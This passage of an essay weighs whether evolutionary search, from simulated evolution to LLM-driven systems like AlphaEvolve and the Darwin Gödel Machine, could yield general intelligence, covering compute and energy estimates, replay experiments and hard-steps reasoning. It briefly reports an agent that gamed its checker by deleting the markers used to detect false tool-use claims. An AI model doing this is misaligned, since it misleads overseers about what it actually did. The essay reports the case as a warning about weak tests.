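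The agent evolved on SWE-bench helped other models, for example raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a one-point gain is weak evidence.

Newer systems loosen some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change how the search chose parents or kept its archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, rather than by the agent's own score alone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions another, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for modifying itself.

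### How much of the work the model does

These searches have two initial states, the program to be improved and the model that proposes changes to it. The program can be trivial or even random, as it was for most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Almost all the complexity is in the model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve relies on what its models can already do, without training them on the problem being solved.

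Novikov and colleagues tested their system with some parts removed. Results got worse when they used only a small model, when they left background information out of the prompt, and when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting improvements build up. So both the model and the evolution contribute. They report no comparison with random mutation in these tests, perhaps because it would obviously fail on programs hundreds of lines long.

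The drop from millions of proposals to thousands looks like the trade-off between computation and initial state, with a more capable model reducing search by a factor of about a thousand. But the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because the problems and prompts also changed. A larger model also takes more computation per proposal, and FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. The bug-fixing experiment is better evidence that a trained model reduces search, but it involved a tiny program.

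### The price of the initial state

The earlier formula for total FLOP, with its populations of animals, doesn't fit this kind of search. A simpler one does:

total FLOP = C + K × (g + e)

C is the computation used to train the model, K is the number of proposals, g is the computation needed to generate each proposal, and e is the computation needed to test it.

One of the largest published estimates of C is the research group Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Developers rarely publish their own figures, and newer models may have used more. The Grok 4 estimate is 200 trillion times smaller than Cotra's 10^41 for all animal brains and 40 million times smaller than the smaller ape run, but about eight times the computation needed to simulate a village of 100 human brains for 20 years.

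The search takes far less computation than training the model did. Suppose it makes 5,000 proposals, and reading the prompt and writing the reply takes 10^16 FLOP each time, which is plausible for a large model. The proposals then take 5 × 10^19 FLOP. If every test used the full 100 hours on a chip running at 10^14 FLOP/s, the tests would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the model took over 2,000 times as much as the proposals and tests together.

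This would change if the search were for a better language model and each test required training one. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training code, but left this out because of the computation required. Eighty full-sized training runs would take 4 × 10^28 FLOP, and 5,000 would take 2.5 × 10^30. The larger figure is still more than ten orders of magnitude below Cotra's, and researchers would test most ideas on small models first.

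None of these totals includes the human work of writing the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 10^13 words. At 15 words a minute, one person would need 1.3 million years to write that much. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the writing would take 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 80 times the estimate for training Grok 4.

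The writers also had to learn what they wrote about, mostly from other people. An upper limit on the computation behind the text is therefore all the computation human brains have ever performed. About 10^11 people have been born, and if they lived for 30 years on average, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP. Whether one counts 10^28 or 10^35 FLOP, the designers don't have to repeat this computation, because people have already done the thinking and written much of it down.

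The model is also large. Llama's 405 billion parameters would fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times the size of the chimpanzee genome. But unlike the genome, these parameters work on an ordinary computer as they are.

### Does human text make a rerun unnecessary?

Many people in AI conclude that rerunning evolution is unnecessary. They see evolution as one way of finding general intelligence, and a very wasteful one. Language models can already do many things that once seemed to require a human mind, and training them took a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. Natural selection also had to produce brains before there was any culture to learn from, whereas a language model can learn from existing human culture from the start.

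Others reply that text records the products of intelligence but not the process that made them. A physics paper presents a theory but usually leaves out the years of wrong ideas that came before it. No book describes the brain's learning process in enough detail for anyone to copy it. A model could therefore become very good at reproducing the products without acquiring whatever let people make them.

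This argument has some force, but some human writing records process as well as product. Textbooks show how to solve problems step by step, and the edits that Lehman and colleagues used record programmers changing their minds. Predicting a product well may also require learning something about how people arrive at it. The 48-multiplication method wasn't in anyone's text, so a model trained on human writing can at least help find things that people had not found.

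The objection is stronger when it concerns the search. Python can express any computation, so these systems could in principle reach any program, but in practice they reach only those a language model is likely to propose. If general intelligence needs a kind of learning that no one has written about and that the model would never suggest, K could be enormous. Random mutation could produce such a program, but it would take far too long.

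The search also needs a test that runs automatically, which Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's main limitation. Many such tests exist in mathematics and programming, but testing an idea in chemistry may require a laboratory experiment. Even in mathematics, writing a good test can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Designing a world that favours intelligence is the same task on a much larger scale.

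A bad test can also reward cheating. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for. A search for general intelligence would need a much broader test that is much harder to fool. Coding benchmarks are a start. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, but this holds only for the part of its ability that consists of coding.

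### Byrnes's argument against the analogy

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that evolution is a poor model of how people will build general intelligence. He divides the analogy into three parts. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one, as evolution searched for the brain. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people don't understand what it has found. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a question without any further evolution. Byrnes thinks any two of these might be true of the first artificial general intelligence, but probably not all three.

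Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write to train a model. A lifetime of learning then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution, designing the code deliberately.

Like Hannun, he points out that people designed aircraft instead of evolving them, and that people had also invented every successful learning algorithm he knew of at the time. He thinks this is because automated search is good at finding things that are very complicated and quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs, but a learning algorithm rests on a few fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run.

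Long trials are a particular problem for a literal rerun of evolution. A human brain takes years to learn to understand the world, so an early artificial version might need months. If each trial took a month and the designers could run 1,000 at once, choosing the best each time would provide at most 1,200 bits of information in ten years, a tiny fraction of what a chimpanzee's genome holds. Byrnes expects that programmers would look at what went wrong and fix it themselves rather than wait for such a slow search.

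He also argues that a design nobody understands would run slowly. Suppose the design has to store and look up facts, and the search can build a way to do this only from matrix multiplications. The search may find one that works, but a programmer who knew what it was for could have used the computer's memory directly, perhaps many orders of magnitude faster.

His claim about learning algorithms needs a small correction. In 2023, Google researchers used an evolutionary search over programs to find Lion, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. The search started from AdamW, which people had designed, so it was closer to improving human work than to rerunning evolution.

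Byrnes admitted that language models are a harder case. Most of GPT-3's design comes from training, and the trained model starts out with a lot of knowledge. He doubted that such a model could keep building on that knowledge without further training, partly because training rewards a model for already knowing the answer, which leaves it less need to learn how to work things out, and partly because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Models have since become much better at working through new problems, so this doubt is now the weakest part of his case.

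AlphaEvolve gets around the limit on text by storing its discoveries in a database and showing the best ones to the model again. The model's parameters stay the same, but the system keeps building on what it has found. The outer search has to keep running while the system works on a problem, so the system is not intelligent in the way the third part of the analogy requires.

How these systems produce mutations also fits Byrnes's view better than Moravec's idea that trial and error would take over when insight failed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the code, looks at what went wrong and suggests a fix, much as an engineer would. The trial and error works as well as it does only because so much insight went into the mutations.

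Starting from a trained language model may be a very good trade for anyone who wants to build general intelligence. But natural selection produced people without any human text to start from, so its success is not evidence that a search starting from a language model will also produce general intelligence.

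## Rerunning evolution from earlier and later points: what it shows about luck

Natural selection produced general intelligence without human text, but it may have needed a great deal of luck. The formula for total FLOP represents luck as R, the expected number of runs before one succeeds. Someone choosing a starting point needs to know whether a later start makes success more likely, and by how much.

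The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying the tape of life" to see whether the same things would evolve again, and remarked that the experiment was impossible. It still is for a whole planet, but biologists have done it on a small scale with bacteria and self-copying programs. In these replay experiments, they revive stored ancestors of different ages, let them evolve again, and count how often a particular trait reappears, which gives a direct estimate of R for each starting point.

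### Bacteria from the freezer

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. His group has grown them ever since in a broth with a little glucose, and regularly freezes samples that it can revive later. The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, cells in one population began to feed on it, and that population grew several times larger. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 30 years.

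The change may have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. If so, old and recent ancestors should be equally likely to evolve it again. Alternatively, earlier mutations may have made the change more likely, which would give recent ancestors a better chance.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, replayed the evolution of citrate use in three sets of experiments. They restarted 72 populations in the original broth, and citrate use evolved again in four. In two larger experiments, they grew cells on plates of citrate, and citrate use evolved in 13 of 3,140 cultures. All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The team also checked 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, and found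 no citrate users.

As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in N tries, we can be 95% confident that its chance per try is below 3/N. For the original ancestor, this puts the chance of evolving citrate use below about one in 2.8 trillion per cell. Replays from later samples succeeded more often, but most still failed, so the earlier mutations made citrate use possible to evolve but still unlikely.

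Lenski's group later worked out much of the genetics. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was normally active only without oxygen. In the successful population, an accidental duplication put a copy of the gene next to a DNA switch that works when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly, but further mutations improved their growth, and they took over the population around generation 33,000.

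The researchers collected 19 new citrate-using mutants from replays. Eight had a similar duplication, six had a piece of mobile DNA inserted in a neighbouring gene, and five had other mutations. So several kinds of mutation could complete the change once the cell was ready.

The preparation itself has been harder to explain. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, connected it to an enzyme that cells use to process carbon. Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep its ability to adapt until competition died down. A weak new ability can easily disappear while other cells are still gaining large, simple improvements.

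Some biologists doubt that history mattered so much. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) defend earlier work in which they and their colleagues selected directly for citrate use and obtained it far sooner than Lenski had. They attribute his long wait to the conditions of his experiment. But the replays used the same conditions for old and recent ancestors, so the ancestor's age did make a difference there. For a designer, the criticism suggests that changing the world can reduce R, as can starting later.

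### Rewards along the way

Avida, the successor to Tierra, makes this kind of experiment much faster. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population had up to 3,600 programs and started with identical copies of a hand-written, 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processor time and so reproduced faster.

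The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. To compute it, a program must use a simpler operation at least five times and coordinate those uses with many other instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, so R was about 2.2.

Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, trying all 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so R was about 2.9. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tested nearly twice as many different programs. By the rule of thumb, the chance of success was probably below 6%, so R was probably at least 17.

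These runs all had the same starting point, so they measure the effect of the world rather than of a later start. They fit the hard-paths argument because the same ability was easy to evolve in one world and apparently very hard in another. They also suggest why a later start could help. In a population the researchers traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions to do it. Evolution had added 27 of those, and all but one were in place before the program could perform EQU. A run that began just before the last mutation would have had very little left to evolve.

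But nobody looking at the programs just before that mutation would have picked out the right ancestor. Only two individuals carried the preceding mutation, which had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this harmful mutation in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability.

### The mutations that made learning likely

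Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, studied an ability closer to intelligence. Their Avida programs had to follow a path, and at every point a program could read a number that indicated whether to go straight on, left or right. The numbers for left and right were different for every program, so programs could not inherit them and had to learn them during their lives.

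Only 16 of 200 populations evolved this kind of learning, so R is 12.5. Most of the others evolved a cruder strategy of making a wrong turn and then correcting it. Ferguson and Ofria chose four lineages that had evolved learning and restarted evolution from points along each of them, 50 times per point. They first restarted from every 50th genetic change, then from every single change in the stretches where the success rate rose most. Each replay ran only for the time that had remained in the original run, so replays from later ancestors were shorter.

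In all four lineages, a single step raised the success rate sharply, by between 36 and 64 percentage points.

| Lineage | Largest single jump in the success rate | Effect on fitness at the time | Further steps before learning appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | to 92% | none | 53 |
| B | from 44% to 80% | helpful | 91 |
| C | up by 64 points | harmful | 26 |
| D | up by 50 points | none | 8 |

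At a success rate of 92%, the expected number of runs, R, is about 1.1. Starting lineage A after its big jump therefore reduced R more than elevenfold, and each run was also shorter. These two reductions multiply, so an estimate based only on the shorter runs would miss most of the saving in computation.

A later start was not always better, though. Lineage A's success rate had already passed 50% at step 432, when the lineage gained a comparison that would later be useful for learning, but it fell to 20% by step 480. The programs had been storing the number for a left turn without using it. Because storing it had no benefit yet, selection couldn't protect the instructions responsible, and further mutations broke them.

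Ferguson (2024) ran a larger study, *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, with completely random paths, so programs no longer always met a left turn before a right one. Learning evolved in 50 of 4,000 populations, or 1.25%, which raises R to 80. An earlier experiment by Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) under similar conditions had produced no learners in 50 runs. That would happen about half the time even if the true chance were 1.25%, so a few dozen failures are weak evidence that learning can't evolve from a given starting point.

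Ferguson replayed all 50 successful lineages and found a significant single-step jump in every one. This claim is probably slightly too strong, because he picked the largest of about 50 noisy differences in each lineage, and the largest will sometimes look significant by chance. But over stretches of 50 steps, the success rate rose by as much as 98 percentage points, far too much to be noise.

### From digital learning to intelligence

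These experiments are the best direct evidence that R can depend strongly on the starting point, but they concern small changes. Using a new food or remembering a number is a long way from general intelligence, and a run of about 3,600 generations provides little evidence about how chances build up over hundreds of millions of years. Pontes and colleagues found that simple reflexes had to evolve first and then became the building blocks for learning. Something like this must be true of intelligence, but nobody knows how many such stages it needs.

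The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They could test any program for learning in moments, and they identified the important mutations only by working backwards from a success. Of the four largest jumps, two came from mutations with no immediate effect and one from a harmful mutation. Ferguson and Ofria found nothing that would have distinguished these mutations from others when they appeared.

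Ferguson and Ofria chose all four lineages because they had evolved learning. Someone who saw only those four would think learning always evolves. People who study the evolution of their own intelligence are in the same position.

### Two hard steps

A hard step in evolution is a necessary transition so improbable that most planets, or most simulation runs, would never pass it. Suppose that human-level intelligence requires two hard steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, and that every other step always succeeds. Suppose also that evolution takes one unit of computation to reach the first hard step, another to get from there to the second, and a third to get from there to intelligence.

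| Where the run starts | Chance of success | Expected runs, R | Total units if every run goes to the end | Total units if designers save each success and restart from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before both hard steps | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,001 |
| Between them | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001 |
| After both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting after both steps makes each run a third as long but cuts the average total computation by a factor of three million. An unlucky search can take more than the average. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 37% probability that 1,000 runs will all fail.

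The last column assumes that designers can save a run and restart from it, as Lenski's group does with its freezer. They would need about 1,000 attempts to pass the first hard step. They could then save the successful run and make another 1,000 attempts from there, so the attempts would add up instead of multiplying. This would remove most of the disadvantage of an early start, but only if the designers could tell when a run had passed a hard step. They would probably notice the first nervous system. If the step were a silent mutation like the one in lineage A, they would have no reason to save that run rather than the others.

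If the million runs were a million planets, on average one would produce people, and they would find that evolution had succeeded on the only planet whose history they know. People on planets where intelligence evolves easily would find the same thing, which is known as the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom consider a much more extreme case, in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that intelligence had evolved on theirs.

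The effect does not apply to most other traits. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar that bats use to find insects. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its existence is good evidence that it is not that hard to evolve. The existence of intelligence does not give us the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

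### Two ways to reason about our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we should infer from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Everyone knows these rules, and you find that your room number is ten or lower.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of being in one of them if it landed tails. So you should be about 99% confident that it landed heads.

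Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before you look at your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, since tails creates 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so you should then think heads and tails are equally likely.

Shulman explains the appeal of SIA with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one number from the phone book on heads or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, you should think the coin probably landed tails. Critics can reply that the people in the phone book exist whether or not the show calls them, whereas nobody was waiting to find out whether they would exist.

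R depends greatly on which assumption you choose. Suppose you start out thinking two theories are equally likely. In one, every Earth-like planet produces intelligence. In the other, intelligence takes the two hard steps in the table, and one planet in a million produces it. If you apply SSA and compare yourself only with other evolved intelligent beings, your existence doesn't change the odds, because on both theories all such beings come from planets where evolution succeeded. The expected number of runs is then about half a million, because the pessimistic theory accounts for almost all of the average. Even if you were 99% confident in the optimistic theory, it would still be about 10,000.

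Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the optimistic theory becomes a million times as likely as the pessimistic one, because it predicts a million times as many people like us. The one-in-a-million chance that R is a million adds only about one run to the average, bringing it to about two.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence evolved late on Earth and that we see no sign of aliens. Given these facts, SIA favours theories on which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but takes several billion years, rather than theories on which it evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, fewer planets would have a history like ours, and aliens might have taken over the Earth before we existed.

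SIA also has implications that many people find hard to accept. If you give any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. It also lets you reach a confident conclusion about biology while almost ignoring the biological evidence. Even if SIA is right, it only implies that evolution on real planets is easy. That would not help someone whose simulation leaves out whatever made it easy.

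### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The details of evolution matter much more under SSA. The observation selection effect guarantees only that we will find at least one lineage that became intelligent, our own. Other lineages need not have become even moderately clever, so clever animals that evolved separately are real evidence.

Crows last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants use tools and pass the mirror test of self-recognition, and some researchers consider them comparable to great apes. Octopuses use tools and, for their size, have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles, although our last common ancestor with them was a simple, wormlike animal.

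If a hard step lay between that worm and animals with fairly complex brains, we would expect to find such animals only among our own ancestors and close relatives. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that evolving these brains from simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

They also give reasons for caution. A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could never extend to human-level intelligence. These animals also all inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and any lucky feature the worm had. Crows and elephants may not be fully independent cases either, because the asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs may have opened the way for both clever birds and clever mammals.

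The lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it might seem that intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, we would expect to see no other on Earth even if intelligence evolves easily.

### Counting hard steps from their timing

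The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival is evidence of hard steps. Intelligence took over four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little more than another billion. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for evolving intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have arrived much earlier. He concluded that it is far longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

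In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter defined a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. He distinguished between theories in which the origin of life was itself a hard step and theories in which life begins easily but becomes intelligent only after one or more hard steps. The first kind of theory is much more favorable for simulation, because a run that starts with a living cell skips the origin of life.

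The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain what we can and cannot infer from timing. In his example, people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that takes 100 hours on average, or even a million years, will have opened about as quickly as one that takes ten hours.

The reason is that a very improbable step has almost the same tiny chance in every year. If we know that it happened in time, it was about equally likely to have happened at any moment. A series of n hard steps therefore divides the habitable period into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, including the gap between the last step and the end of the period. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the chance that intelligence would arrive at least as early as it did is:

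(4.4 / 5.5)^n

For one hard step this is 80%, for three 51%, for seven 21%, for 20 about 1%, and for 100 about two in ten billion. So the timing makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely, but a few remain plausible. The estimate also depends on the length of the habitable period. Carter assumed about ten billion years and put the limit at three steps.

Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to conclude that our ancestors almost certainly passed at most one hard step after they separated from chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced people, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the last seven million is about 1%. The model limits only the number of hard steps, not how unlikely each one was. Our fossil record would look the same whether a single step had a chance of one in a thousand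 or one in a trillion.

In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps is roughly proportional to the length of the run raised to the power n, as long as the chance stays small. With three hard steps, a run that lasts ten times as long is a thousand times as likely to succeed, while ten separate runs of the original length are only ten times as likely. If an early start leaves several unrecognisable hard steps ahead, designers should use their computation on a few very long runs.

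One kind of bad luck would not show up in the timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most are of a type that can never support human-level intelligence, and the first type to appear takes over and prevents others from evolving. Most planets would then reach a dead end early. The few that succeeded would show no suspicious delay, so Carter's method would not count this as a hard step, although it would increase R just as much.

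### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject the idea that we need hard steps to explain our history. They propose that none of the transitions leading to humans was intrinsically improbable, but that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for some of them. On this view, humans arrived late because those transitions became possible only one after another, as conditions changed.

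Oxygen is the clearest example, because large, active animals need a lot of it and the early atmosphere had almost none. If animals like us could not have lived before the last tenth or so of the Earth's history, it is not surprising that we evolved then. This weakens Carter's argument that intelligence cannot be easy to evolve, since it would then have arrived much earlier.

Defenders of hard steps often point to transitions that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of cells with a nucleus. Mills and colleagues think causes other than improbability can explain these. For instance, several lineages might have made the same transition, with all but one dying out. Or the first lineage to make it might have prevented others from doing so, as humans may have done with intelligence.

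Their alternative is plausible, but one planet's history is consistent with both accounts. An easy transition that had to wait for oxygen and a hard step that happened to occur at about the same time would leave similar records. Even if the transitions happened when they did because they had to wait for suitable conditions, some could still have been improbable once those conditions existed.

The value of starting a simulation late depends on which account is right. If Mills and colleagues are right, designers who start early and know which conditions mattered can provide oxygen from the beginning and skip much of the waiting. R may then be close to one, and starting later would save only simulated time. If there were hard steps, providing the right conditions would not be enough, and starting late would be far more valuable.

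### What a later start protects against

A late start therefore serves partly as insurance against hard steps. A run that starts with the first neurons avoids any hard step in the origin of life, of complex cells or of neurons themselves. If the evidence from octopuses and crows is sound, starting with apes adds little protection, because few hard steps lie between worms and clever animals. But if that evidence is misleading and there was one hard step in between, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected computation for a start with neurons rises from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP. The ape run's total stays between 2 × 10^34 and 2 × 10^36 FLOP, so the neuron run would need between 50 million and five billion times as much computation.

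A simulation that starts with apes would still have to get past any hard step between apes and people. An accurate copy of a human brain would already be past every hard step. It is less clear whether a language model would be, because it learned from what people wrote and not from their brains.

The insurance also depends on how the designers obtain their starting point. When Lenski's group thaws a bacterium, the cell contains every mutation its ancestors accumulated, whether or not anyone has noticed them, but a reconstructed ape would contain only what its designers knew to include. In lineage A, the mutation that raised the success rate to 92% had no effect on what the program could do at the time. Someone who rebuilt that program from its behaviour could easily have left the mutation out, and only letting the copy evolve would have revealed the difference. Researchers can run that test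 50 times in Avida, but running it once for apes would take at least 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

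## From computation to energy, dates and forecasts

A run that starts with apes would take at least 2 × 10^34 FLOP, and one that starts with the first neurons would take about 10^41. Whether either run is feasible depends on how much energy the computers would use and when anyone could pay for them.

### Winfield's estimate

In 2014, Alan Winfield argued in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* that energy alone would probably rule out evolving human-level AI. He was responding to Chalmers and others, who expected that if people evolved such an AI, they could soon improve the process and evolve something better.

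Winfield, a roboticist, first estimated how much energy natural evolution had used. For an upper bound, he added up the sunlight that living things had captured. He assumed 3,000 exajoules (EJ) a year for the 390 million years since plants spread across the land, and half that for the three billion years before. The total is about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. For a lower bound, he counted only our own ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to hominids. At each stage he multiplied the energy one individual used before reproducing by the size of the population and the number of generations. He got about 8,000 EJ, but every line of his table is ten times too high. His inputs give about 790 EJ, compared with the 539 EJ that people used in 2010.

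The two bounds are nearly ten orders of magnitude apart because nobody knows how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to evolve. The lower bound leaves out even the plants and insects our ancestors depended on. Winfield thinks it is almost certainly impossible to work out which species mattered.

He used a simple formula for the energy needed for artificial evolution, E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. His example was a robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons. Testing 100 robots per generation for 1,000 generations might take a good PC ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules. He thought e could be 10^10 to 10^12 times higher for a creature with as many synapses as a human, and higher still because complex creatures need longer tests.

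Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), also by Winfield, used this to estimate a total. He put e at 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 EJ, for a human-equivalent creature and multiplied it by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover generations, populations, other species and failed runs. The result was 100,000 EJ, or about 200 years of the world's energy use.

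This calculation seems to mistake the energy used by the whole robot run for the energy used by one test. It multiplies 9,000 kilojoules by 10^10 to get about 10^14 kilojoules, but the 9,000 kilojoules covered all 100,000 tests, so a single test used 90 joules. Scaling that up gives between 1 and 90 EJ for a million creatures, or at most two months of world energy use. On the other hand, each robot test took about a third of a second of computer time, while a creature with human-level intelligence might need years to learn anything worth testing. A million creatures is also very few for a process that took hundreds of millions of years in nature. The 200 years could therefore be far too high or far too low.

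### Energy with today's chips, and the physical limit

A total in FLOP leads to a more direct estimate. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in low precision and uses about a kilowatt, so it performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule. The world now uses roughly 600 EJ, or 6 × 10^20 joules, a year. For all animal brains since the first neurons, this gives:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 joules, or about 170 million years of world energy use

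Better chips would reduce this only up to a point. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit. If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed for evolution, no ordinary computer could do more than about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. That is 300,000 to 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips.

| Computation | FLOP | World energy use, today's chips | World energy use, at the limit |
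| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 26 seconds | under a tenth of a millisecond |
| A run from apes, near the middle of its range | 10^35 | 170 years | 26 minutes to 4 hours |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 170 million years | 50 to 500 years |
| Atoms, at one operation per second each | 10^60 | 2 × 10^27 years | 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 years |

So even with perfect chips, simulating all those brains would take decades or centuries of the world's energy, unless better algorithms also reduced the number of operations. The run from apes is infeasible with today's chips, but the physical limit does not rule it out.

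The limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer in deep space could use less energy. Ahuja and Schmidt note that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would escape the limit. The Sun gives off 10^29 joules in under five minutes, so this is not a large amount in astronomical terms. It is also only about 2% of Winfield's upper bound for the energy that life has captured. Evolution had enough energy for such a search because life captured it over billions of years.

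### How Cotra turned FLOP into years

Cotra's 2020 forecast did not hold chips or algorithms fixed. In her model, a training run becomes affordable when:

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × savings from better algorithms ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

Each of the three factors on the left grows steadily and then levels off.

| Factor | Value in 2025 | Growth | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
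| Spending on one run | $1 billion | doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Savings from algorithms | about 4 times, compared with 2020 | doubles every 2 to 3 years | 10^5 for the evolution anchor |

According to Epoch AI, she derived the cap from spending on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. One per cent of US GDP was about $200 billion in 2020, and she assumed GDP would grow by 3% a year.

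Multiplying the first two values gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest run of 2025, close to the later estimate for Grok 4. If each factor grows at a constant rate until it reaches its cap, their product passes 10^41 in about 2078. By then a single run costs $1.1 trillion, a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP, and better algorithms have reduced the computation required by a factor of 100,000.

Cotra's curves slow gradually, and she spread the requirement over several orders of magnitude. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the chance that the evolution anchor is affordable does not reach 50% until around 2090, and it is still about 50% in 2100 because hardware and algorithms have reached their caps and only GDP is still growing.

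The evolution anchor had little effect on Cotra's overall forecast. She gave it a weight of 10%, compared with 65% for three estimates based on training a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. She gave another 10% to an estimate based on the size of the genome, 5% to one based on a human lifetime, and the last 10% to the possibility that all these estimates were too low. Her model gave a 78% chance that enough computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2100, and the evolution anchor contributed only about five of those percentage points.

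### What moves the date

Once the other factors have reached their caps, making the requirement ten times larger delays the date it can be met by 78 years, the time the economy takes to grow tenfold at 3% a year. The table uses the simplified version of Cotra's model, in which each factor grows at a constant rate until it reaches its cap.

| FLOP required | Reason for the change | Year affordable |
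| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^35 | a later start removes six orders of magnitude | 2047 |
| 10^41 | Cotra's estimate | 2078 |
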